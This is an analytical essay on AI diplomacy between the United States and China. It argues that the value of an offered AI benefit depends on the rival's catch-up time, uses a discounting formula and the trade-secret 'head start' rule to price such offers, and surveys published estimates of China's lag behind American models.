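# How the value of an offered AI benefit shrinks as a rival's catch-up time falls

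## Offers of AI benefits in exchange for concessions

Several writers on AI policy have proposed that the country leading in AI offer a rival some of the benefits in exchange for concessions. The leader would share its AI systems, the hardware that runs them, or part of the money they earn, and the rival would accept limits on its own AI work, admit inspectors or give political support. The idea borrows from nuclear diplomacy, in which the United States helped other countries use atomic energy peacefully and they accepted rules against the spread of weapons. Most of the proposals have the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though the reasoning would work just as well with the roles reversed.

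If a rival could soon develop an offered AI benefit itself, the offer is worth only the time it saves. As the rival's own AI improves, it has less reason each year to make concessions for the same benefit.

Suppose the United States lets Chinese firms and ministries use the best American AI model, and in return China agrees to cap the size of its training runs (the long computations in which developers build models from data) and let inspectors check its data centres. If Chinese developers would otherwise need four years to build a model as good, accepting gives China four years of use that it would have gone without. If they would need only four months, accepting gives China four months of use, and in the fifth month it is worse off than if it had refused, because its own training is still capped and it depends on a foreign supplier for something it could have made at home. If the United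 States shared each new model as it appeared, China would gain a few months with every release, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

In this example, China's gain shrinks as the time it would need to catch up alone falls. The harm from the cap does not shrink with it and if anything grows, because a limit on training hurts a country most when it is about to train a good model.

### What the rival gets by refusing

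The American offer is an inducement, a benefit offered on condition that the other side does or refrains from something. The cap on training is the concession. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) recommend compellence, which means getting a rival to act by threatening harm. They expect China to refuse any agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade. An offer of AI access loses force as Chinese AI improves, but a threat to ordinary trade does not, because losing that trade hurts China about as much whether it is four months or four years behind.

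In practice, offering a benefit is hard to distinguish from lifting a penalty. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Washington would see lifting the restriction as a gift, while Beijing would see it as the end of a penalty.

Whether China accepts depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses and carries on alone. That depends largely on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of the most advanced models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Export controls, government rules that ban or require licences for the sale of particular goods abroad, are meant to preserve that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and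 chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial stake in this view. Steinfeld (2025) takes the aim of slowing Chinese AI as given but argues that the controls in many ways fail, or risk failing, to achieve it.

Export controls, if they work, lengthen the time the rival would need alone, which makes whatever the leader might later offer worth more. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* also considers what the rival can do alone, and proposes tying the quality of the chips that America sells to the performance of the chips that China makes. The buyer would then gain little in quality over chips made in China, but it would still gain in quantity. That could matter a good deal, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips.

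Chinese users can also get American capability without a deal by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) anyone may download and run. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their flagship models, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was widely available around the world, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Official access would therefore give Chinese users something they lack, but it is worth only the margin between the best closed model and the best one they can download or build. By September 2026 that margin looked small in some areas. Chinese companies' models often cost less to use than the advanced American ones and by some measures matched them, according to KPBS's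 *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT. KPBS reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers already have part of what the United States would be offering.

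### The proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one version of the bargain, which he calls an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then have AI-based military superiority as a stick and the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot, which it would share with more and more countries in exchange for their support of its strategy to promote democracy.

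In Amodei's strategy, the coalition offers AI benefits first to countries other than its main rivals. It turns to the rivals last, after it has isolated them, when he hopes they will be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else: "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". That is about the largest concession a leader in AI could ask for. He adds that the rivals would also avoid having to "fight a superior foe", so the strategy relies partly on compellence.

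Amodei allows that the coalition's advantage may be only temporary. That could be enough to win over countries with no prospect of building powerful AI themselves. But the rivals are the countries best able to catch up, and the plan makes its offer to them later, when a temporary advantage would be running out. The offer to the rivals therefore depends on Amodei's hope that the democracies can make their advantage durable.

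In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable humans) to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal only once it is clear that America will win the race to build it. China would get a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs, and a share of the peaceful benefits. The United States would get rules against the spread of dangerous systems, safety norms and some stability. He argues that China would accept because it would know that it could not win, which in bargaining terms means its alternative to a deal would have become much worse.

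He has little hope for a treaty before that point. When the race is tight, either side could break an agreement with a secret crash programme, and both would know that this was possible. He wants a lead of about two years and thinks a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety.

Aschenbrenner also describes how the lead could vanish. Writing in 2024, he judged that China could make chips adequate for AI, with Huawei's product perhaps two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent. He also noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Above all, he expected Chinese spies to steal the key algorithms or the finished models unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon. Each of these would shorten China's catch-up time, so his deal is available only if none of them has worked.

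Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also from 2024, is named for and modelled on "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the United States would propose an alliance whose members commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk models from countries outside. The concession sought is adherence to safety rules. How much a country wants to join depends on how much it needs the members' models, so membership appeals least to a country that trains its own at nearly the same level, which is also the country whose adherence matters most.

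In their GovAI report, Dennis and colleagues survey three things that a leading state or company could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. They focus largely on poorer countries but also see sharing as a diplomatic tool. A leader could make access conditional on compliance with safety rules, and it could reduce racing by making it less bad to come second. If the promise is credible, they write, a state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by running a risky race. They also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can backfire, because it narrows the gap and may draw in a lagging state that would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

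Dennis and colleagues are close to Aschenbrenner on offers to a competitor, which they also tie to a large lead. They raise the possibility for scenarios in which the United States has used its lead to gain an extremely dominant position, and they expect such programmes to meet greater political and security difficulties than sharing with other countries. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner works out how large a lead would get the rival to accept, and Aschenbrenner's two years is only his estimate of the lead that safety requires.

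In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis come closest to identifying the weakness in the opening example when they warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. People in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models was falling fast. Their warning is about the whole world, but it applies even more to a rival with strong laboratories, which can build its own models as well as buy access to others.

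Dennis and colleagues also note that a leader can go back on its word, which would leave a country that had planned around the benefit more exposed than before it accepted. The yearly chance of this is the cut-off risk, and a prudent rival will value any offer less to account for it.

China also offers AI benefits. Its Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its fundamental principles and includes help with AI infrastructure for poorer countries, while the United States has pledged $100 million for similar purposes. A country with offers from both can more easily refuse either one, so each offer reduces the concessions that the other can secure.

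### Tegmark's objection

The MIT researcher Max Tegmark rejects the coalition strategy at an earlier step. In *The Hopium Wars*, published soon after Amodei's essay, he reads the essay's words about scaling quickly as a euphemism for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

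If he is right, the size of the offered benefit hardly matters, because the leader can only make its offer attractive by getting far ahead, which is what causes the disaster. He would have each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Nobody would then need to offer China benefits in exchange for restraint. Controllable "tool AI" could go ahead at full speed, and AGI would wait until someone could show that it was safe.

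Tegmark's objection depends on two judgements. The first is that a way to control AI will not arrive in time, which he bases on his own knowledge of the field and which Amodei and Aschenbrenner do not accept. The second is that Western racing causes Chinese racing, which Aschenbrenner's essay partly supports. Aschenbrenner predicts an all-out Chinese effort once China's leaders have seen dramatic leaps in AI capability, soaring revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters. By his account, American companies in 2024 were well ahead and had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had. A slower West would give Beijing less to react to, though progress by China's own developers might still set off the same effort. But Tegmark's picture of two sides sprinting to the finish leaves out Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a large lead to slow down for safety. The objection is strongest against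 a leader that still has to race for its advantage, and much weaker against one that already has a comfortable lead and wants to trade some of it for safety.

### Amodei's 2026 essay and Beijing's answer

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The last of his three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He accepts that global pacing needs China's cooperation, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes his caveat that compliance is hard to verify.

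Under the 2024 proposal, the leader's rivals would give up competing, whereas under the 2026 proposal China and the United States would both slow down, each in return for the other doing so. Slower American progress at the frontier is in a sense a benefit to China, and it keeps its value as China catches up.

Amodei still supports coercive measures, however, and opposes any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds curbs on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Each measure limits China's ability to obtain advanced AI without a deal.

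To Beijing, this is a request to slow down while staying behind. A Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a plan for containment. Each side fears the other's lead. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and KPBS reported that a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere.

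Tightening export controls to bargain from strength has two opposing effects on the value of a later offer. American controls lengthen the time China would need to catch up alone, which makes American access more valuable. They also show the Chinese government how readily Washington cuts off supply, which makes it expect a higher risk of being cut off after accepting an offer.

### How to judge an offer

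The value of an offered AI benefit depends on how much delay it would spare the rival. Estimating that delay takes evidence about how far behind the rival is and how fast it is moving. The form of the benefit also matters, because after a quarrel a rival would keep a copy of a model but lose rented access. With these estimates, an analyst can work out how many months of lead the leader needs before a given concession becomes worth accepting. Before writing terms meant to hold their value as the gap closes, the leader should check whether even a short delay could be worth a great deal, as it might be if a few months could settle a military contest. It should also compare the estimates with past offers to countries that could have built the technology themselves.

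## Pricing an offer by the delay it removes

A first estimate of what the saved time is worth to the rival needs only three quantities. The benefit b is what the capability adds each year to what the rival gets from the AI it already has. The catch-up time T is measured in years. The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which the rival marks down future benefits. At 5%, a benefit of $100 is worth about $95 today if it arrives in a year and about $61 if it arrives in ten.

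### The delay value

Suppose the rival accepts the offer and gains b a year from today onwards. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit that arrives in t years counts today at the fraction e^(−rt) of its size, where e ≈ 2.718. The discounted benefits of all future years add up to b/r. If the capability yields $100bn a year and r is 5%, the total is $2,000bn.

If the rival refuses, it gets none of this until year T, and b a year from then on. This is the same stream of benefits starting T years later, so today it is worth (b/r)e^(−rT). Subtracting it from the value of accepting gives the delay value:

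V = b/r − (b/r)e^(−rT) = b(1 − e^(−rT))/r

The benefits after year T cancel out because the rival has them either way. This leaves only the discounted benefits of the years the rival would otherwise spend waiting. When T is short, discounting hardly matters, and V is close to b times T.

With b = $100bn and r = 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Catch-up time | b × T | Delay value |
|---|---|---|
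| Half a year | $50bn | $49bn |
| 1 year | $100bn | $98bn |
| 2 years | $200bn | $190bn |
| 5 years | $500bn | $442bn |
| 10 years | $1,000bn | $787bn |
| Never catches up | – | $2,000bn |

The $100bn and the 5% are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and halving b would halve every figure in the last column. The proportions matter more than the amounts. To a rival half a year behind, the offer is worth about 2.5% of what it is worth to a country that could never build the capability. Access would be worth $363bn to China if it needed four years to match the American model, and $33bn if it needed four months.

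An analyst can also get b wrong by forgetting that it counts only the gain over the models China already has. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models an AI provider and the firms that use its system, treats competition the same way, with a second provider or an open-weight model giving the firms a better outside option. If China's own models already brought in $70bn a year of a possible $100bn, b would be $30bn a year, and half a year's delay would be worth about $15bn.

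In the formula, the rival gains nothing until year T and then catches up all at once. A real laboratory improves from month to month, so the margin also narrows during the wait. If a $100bn margin closed steadily over one year, the delay would be worth about $49bn instead of $98bn. The table's figures for short delays are therefore roughly double what they should be for a rival that catches up gradually.

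### Lag and catch-up time

T is the time the rival needs to reach the offered capability. It is easy to confuse with the lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower with a lag of six months that needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower slows down because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Using the lag as T would price the leader's capability at $49bn, half the $98bn given by the catch-up time.

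The answer changes if the leader keeps advancing. A rival that stays six months behind reaches today's best model in six months, so the lag is the right measure of the delay that an offer of today's model removes.

Catch-up time can also fall during an agreement. In Gan's example both countries pause, but their stocks of compute keep growing, so the follower could reach the frozen frontier sooner if it broke the deal later. Its catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. At the illustrative b and r, the value of access to that frontier would fall from $98bn to $47bn, even though the gap in capability had not changed. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the outset, which makes the offer worth $36bn. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures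 Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates of China's position.

### How long the concession lasts

Set against the delay value is the cost of what the rival gives up. Suppose the concession costs it c a year, for ever. By the same sum as before, a permanent cost of c a year is worth c/r today. The rival gains by accepting only if c/r is less than V, and the r on each side cancels to leave

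c/b < 1 − e^(−rT)

So a permanent concession has to cost less each year than a certain fraction of the yearly benefit, and that fraction depends only on the discount rate and the catch-up time.

| Catch-up time | Largest permanent concession, r = 5% | Largest permanent concession, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 2.5% of b | 9.5% of b |
| 2 years | 9.5% of b | 33% of b |
| 10 years | 39% of b | 86% of b |

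A rival half a year behind, with a discount rate of 5%, would refuse any permanent concession that cost it more than $2.5bn a year, even in return for a capability worth $100bn a year. The offer would give it the capability only half a year sooner, but the cost of the concession would continue forever.

If a concession lasts only as long as the delay, the rival gains b a year for T years and gives up c a year for the same T years, so it comes out ahead whenever c is less than b. With a catch-up time of half a year and a discount rate of 5%, that limit on c is about forty times the limit for a permanent concession. A concession lasting D years is worth accepting if c(1 − e^(−rD)) is less than b(1 − e^(−rT)). At the same catch-up time and rate, the rival could give up as much as 26% of b a year for two years, 11% for five years or 6% for ten.

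The deal must also be worthwhile for the leader, and a six-month cap on Chinese training gives the United States only six months of Chinese restraint. Proposals for AI deals tend to ask for much more. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wanted rivals to give up competing with democracies, an essentially permanent concession. A single transfer of today's models would not come close to compensating a country half a year behind for that. A continuing supply would do better. If the leader released a new model every year, each adding $100bn a year to what the previous one yielded, sharing them all would save the rival half a year of delay per release, worth about $49bn each time. The rival would then keep receiving benefits for as long as it kept its side of the deal, though it would have to trust the leader to go on supplying them.

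A less patient rival will accept a permanent concession more readily. With a catch-up time of half a year, raising the discount rate from 5% to 20% raises the limit from 2.5% of b to 9.5%, the same as for a patient rival two years behind. The impatient rival's delay value is slightly lower, at $48bn, but it discounts the distant years of the concession much more heavily. A permanent cost of $5bn a year has a present value of $100bn at 5% and $25bn at 20%, so the patient rival refuses that concession and the impatient one accepts.

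Doubt about whether a permanent concession will last has a similar effect. If the rival saw a 10% chance each year that the concession would lapse and expected to keep the capability anyway, a cost of c a year would have a present value of c/0.15 instead of c/0.05. The most it would accept per year to remove a half-year delay would then be about 7.4% of b. The leader would value such a concession less for the same reason.

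### Development costs, long odds and uncertain dates

The simple formula omits several things that make an offer worth more than the table suggests, including the money the rival would have spent catching up. If China would otherwise spend $20bn a year for two years to reach the offered capability, and accepting the offer let it stop, the saving would be worth about $38bn today, on top of the $190bn delay value. But a government worried about being cut off would probably keep its own laboratories running as insurance, and would then save little.

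The chance that the rival never catches up can matter far more. Suppose China had a 90% chance of reaching the capability in half a year and a 10% chance of never reaching it. The offer would be worth $49bn in the first case and $2,000bn in the second. Its expected value would be $244bn, of which $200bn comes from the 10% chance that China never succeeds. That is five times what the offer would be worth if China were certain to succeed in half a year.

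Even a rival that never catches up would lose only a limited amount, because no AI model stays valuable for ever. If newer systems would make this one worthless after ten years, the most a rival could lose by never having it is ten years of benefit, or $787bn. The offer would then be worth $123bn, still two and a half times the simple figure. A rival will use its own estimate of these odds when deciding whether to accept, so an offer that looks generous to the American government may look poor to a Chinese government confident of its engineers.

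Uncertainty about the date of catching up does much less, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the rival is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long it has already been trying, and would take two years on average. The formula then becomes

V = b/(r + 1/m)

where m is the average catch-up time. With m at two years, V is about $182bn, against $190bn if the rival were sure to take exactly two years. Uncertainty lowers the figure because the extra years in the slow cases lie further in the future, where discounting bites harder, so they add less than the missing years in the fast cases take away.

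Under the same assumption, the rival has an even chance of success within about 1.4 years, which is less than the average time because a few very slow outcomes pull the average up. Putting 1.4 years into the simple formula gives $135bn, well short of $182bn. An analyst who asks experts when China will "probably" catch up is likely to hear something close to 1.4 years, and will underprice the offer.

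Being early may also help a country win something that latecomers cannot get. The formula leaves this out, since b is the same whenever the rival gets the capability and whoever else has it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates impatience from the wish to win such a prize in a model of three laboratories racing for commercial leadership. At the speed they race, one more month of delay would lower their cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.083, and they still choose not to wait. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only a third of the danger it creates would explain passing up a month that lowered the hazard by 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest.

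Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, so the size of that remainder depends partly on that assumption. The result also concerns laboratories rather than states. But if governments are competing for a comparable prize, a price based on discounting alone leaves out most of what the rival wants from arriving early.

### The "head start" rule in American courts

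Judges in the United States have been pricing such delays for decades in disputes over trade secrets. A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but the Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974) that it gives no protection against independent invention or reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how its maker built it. Someone who steals a secret has therefore often gained only time, since he could have learned it lawfully a little later.

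Courts applied this approach to bans on using a secret before they applied it thoroughly to money awards. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co* (1974), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, approved an order that barred Head from using one of K-2's secrets for two years and another for one year. The judges wrote that the ban should last as long as Head would have needed to develop its ski without the secrets, by reverse engineering or its own research. The trial judge had relied on the same court's 1965 ruling in *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company*.

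The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states, applies the principle by limiting both bans and compensation to the wrongdoer's "lead time" over honest competitors. According to the drafters' comments, a ban should last only as long as necessary to remove that lead. In their example, company B steals a secret from company A, and a court orders B not to use it. Company C then lawfully reverse-engineers the secret. Once B's lead time has gone, the court should lift the order, because holding B back any further would only reduce competition. This is much like a concession that expires with the delay it was exchanged for.

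The drafters also prohibited counting a gain twice. They pointed to a case in which IBM may have recovered both the rentals it lost to a rival that copied it and the development costs the rival saved in winning the same customers. A similar mistake is possible with an AI offer. If an estimate of what a training cap would cost China already accounts for the money China would no longer spend on training, adding that money to the delay value counts it twice.

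The fullest recent application came in a dispute over light sensors that adjust a screen's brightness to its surroundings. During merger talks in the summer of 2004, the sensor maker Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions (TAOS) showed a competitor, Intersil, the design of an unreleased sensor. The design alternated covered and uncovered light detectors one for one so that a processor could subtract the infrared light. The talks failed in August, and Intersil put the design into its own products. TAOS sued in 2008, and in 2015 a jury awarded it $48.8m of Intersil's profits on sales up to March 2014.

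The Federal Circuit threw that award out in *Texas Advanced Optoelectronic v. Renesas Electronics America* (2018). Intersil was liable for misusing only one of the three secrets that TAOS had claimed, and a judge should have set the sum instead of a jury. The court also objected to the period the award covered. TAOS had released a product containing the design in early 2005, and Intersil had taken one apart by January 2006, after which it could have used the design lawfully. The court held that protection ended once Intersil had had enough time to recreate the design in its own products. More than 90% of the award came from sales from 2008 onwards, and TAOS had not limited its claim to the head start that Intersil had gained.

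The case went back to the trial court, which had to decide when Intersil could first have learned the secret honestly and how long it would then have needed to compete. Intersil had earlier suggested 22 months but later argued for at most 7. The judge settled on 26 months, because Intersil had taken that long to develop a realistically competitive product and had "lagged far behind the competition" when it took the secret. He awarded about $8.5m of profits, plus punitive damages of twice that.

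The Federal Circuit decided the second appeal, *AMS-OSRAM USA Inc. v. Renesas Electronics America, Inc*, in April 2025. It kept the 26-month head start but moved its beginning from January 2006, when Intersil took the sensor apart, to the end of February 2005, when Intersil could have done so, since the work would have taken about a week. The head start therefore ended in April 2007. In *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas* (2025), the law professor Dennis Crouch lists this first among the court's notable holdings. He describes the head start as running from when the competitor could have reverse-engineered the secret, whether or not it had yet done so.

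The same goes for an AI offer. A country that could build the offered model in a year if it tried has a catch-up time of one year, even if it is using its compute for something else. Intersil's two intervals were a week to learn the design and 26 months to make a product that could compete. Knowing how a leading model works is also only part of being able to build one.

The judges made one exception to the strict time limit. Apple approved Intersil's sensor for the iPod Touch in September 2006, during the head start, but Intersil did not start selling to Apple until June 2007, after the head start had ended. The judges still counted all the profit from those sales, because Intersil would not have won the approval without the stolen design. They excluded the sales for the iPhone 3G, which resulted from events after April 2007.

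So an advantage won during the delay can outlast it. The simple formula leaves this out because everything after year T cancels. Even a modest lasting advantage makes a large difference to the offer's value when the delay is short. If half a year of early access also gave the rival an extra $1bn a year forever afterward (one-hundredth of b), the offer would be worth about $69bn instead of $49bn.

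The judges also upheld a royalty for breach of contract, based on a hypothetical ten-year licence. Intersil objected that nobody would take a ten-year licence for information that would be public within months, and which its own agreement left it free to use after three years. But the jury had heard testimony that Intersil would have agreed, for the benefit of "entering the market sooner" when the market was moving fast. By the formula, this could have made sense, since a 26-month head start at a 5% discount rate justifies paying up to about 26% of the yearly benefit each year for ten years.

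### Where the comparison with trade secrets fails

The delay value, meaning what the rival gains by getting the benefit sooner, is the most the leader can get in return for an offer. A rival that gave up that much would gain nothing from the deal and have no reason to sign. The actual price will be somewhere below that limit, depending on how the two sides bargain and on what the leader loses by sharing.

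Courts also estimate the delay after the fact. The judges in the sensor case had documents, witnesses and Intersil's actual product history, and the two sides still argued for delays ranging from 7 to 26 months. At $100bn a year, a 7-month delay is worth about $57bn and a 26-month delay about $205bn. An analyst pricing an AI offer has to forecast the delay, and if the rival accepts, nobody will observe how long it would have taken to catch up alone.

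The law also lets a competitor catch up by honest means. TAOS could keep its design secret, but it could not stop Intersil from buying the sensor and taking it apart. The United States tries to slow China's catch-up by restricting chips, and it disputes whether distillation, which resembles reverse engineering in some ways, is an honest means. The leader therefore partly determines the catch-up time it uses to price its offer.

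Finally, Intersil wanted money, so profits on light sensors were a fair measure of what it gained. A government may want advanced AI for its armed forces, or to avoid depending on a country it distrusts, and sales figures don't measure what half a year of either benefit is worth. The formula still works if someone can put a figure on b, but for military uses that figure will be a political judgement.

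## Estimating how long the rival would need on its own

Every price in the previous section depends on T, the rival's catch-up time. Published figures rarely give T. Most describe the capability gap or the lag, so an analyst has to estimate T from those.

Epoch AI scores AI models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of 8 points (the capability gap) and four months (the lag). Neither figure measures how long an open-weight developer would need to reach today's best closed model. That time depends on how fast the developer is moving and how much of its speed comes from learning from the leader.

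### A follower that learns from the leader

In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap.

If the leader stops, a gap of size G shrinks by a + dG a month. Solving that equation gives the time until the gap reaches zero:

T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG/a at the moment the leader stops

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the initial ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If u is 4, the follower initially gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

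Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. Call the gap 100 units. To keep pace, the follower must have been advancing as fast as the leader, at 16.7 units a month. A catch-up time of 12 months then requires u to be about 3.9 and d about 13% a month, which splits the 16.7 units into 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from the follower's own research. After the leader stops, the race goes like this:

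| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lag because its progress slows. It closes 41 units in the first three months but only 12 in the last three, when it has little left to copy and its own research is slow.

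Gan assumed the 12 months and worked backwards to the diffusion share, meaning the share of Chinese progress that comes from American work. Nobody has measured that share, and it changes the catch-up time a great deal, because a follower that does its own work keeps its speed when the leader stops. Gan also runs a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time, for a follower that is six months behind in every case. The follower would catch a halted leader in 12 months if diffusion supplied 81% of its initial progress, 9.1 months at 61%, 7.6 months at 41%, and 6 months with no diffusion.

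### Which figure fits which offer

If a leader offers today's model and will keep training, T equals the rival's current lag, provided the rival keeps pace. More precisely, T is the lag at the time the rival reaches today's model. A rival that is six months behind now but losing ground might take eight months to get there.

The longer figure applies when the deal also halts the leader. Suppose the United States and China both stop training stronger models, and China gets access to the American ones. If China considers leaving a year later, continued access saves it the full catch-up time, because the American models would not improve at least until the United States noticed and resumed training. The calculation is different on the day of signing, because the United States would normally be free to continue training if China refused. China would then reach the level of today's American model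 in about six months, but the Americans would have a better one by that time.

A leader that slows down without stopping is an intermediate case. By Gan's formulas, the gap drifts towards (v − a)/d, where v is the leader's new speed. If the leader in the example halved its speed, the gap would shrink from 100 units towards 37. At 37 units, the follower would need about 6.8 months to catch up if the leader then stopped, down from 12. The follower would never overtake while the leader kept moving faster than the follower's own research, but the benefit the leader could offer would be worth less.

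### A pause makes the catch-up shorter

The catch-up time falls during a pause because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower that broke the agreement after a year would do its own research twice as fast as it could have when the pause began.

As a rough estimate from the simple formula, doubling a halves u from 3.9 to about 2, which cuts ln(1 + u)/d from 12 months to about 8.2. The time falls by less than half because extra chips don't speed up diffusion in this model. Gan's fuller version gives 8.6 months. Meanwhile, the lag grows over time because the date when the leader was at the follower's level gets further away.

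| Length of the pause so far | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time | Delay value at b = $100bn, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 units | 6 months | 12 months | $98bn |
| 1 year | 100 units | 18 months | 8.6 months | $70bn |
| 2 years | 100 units | 30 months | 5.7 months | $47bn |

Only the catch-up time shows that American access is losing value. An official who tracked the gap would think the American position had held steady, and one who tracked the lag would think it had improved fivefold. How fast access loses value depends on Gan's assumptions about compute. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove this cause of the decline.

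### What the measurements say

Most published estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects later findings, including a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

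| Source | Who trails whom, and at what | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American, overall index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, overall index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
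| AISI | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable guide to how far China is behind because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China. If so, the open-weight lag will overstate how far behind China is.

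The table does not show a clear trend. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed, while Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months to four. Projecting a steady closing of the gap from AISI's figures alone would mean drawing a strong conclusion from one field.

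### Why the measurements disagree

The estimate depends heavily on which tests the evaluator uses. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On mathematics competitions, V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek compared it with. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%.

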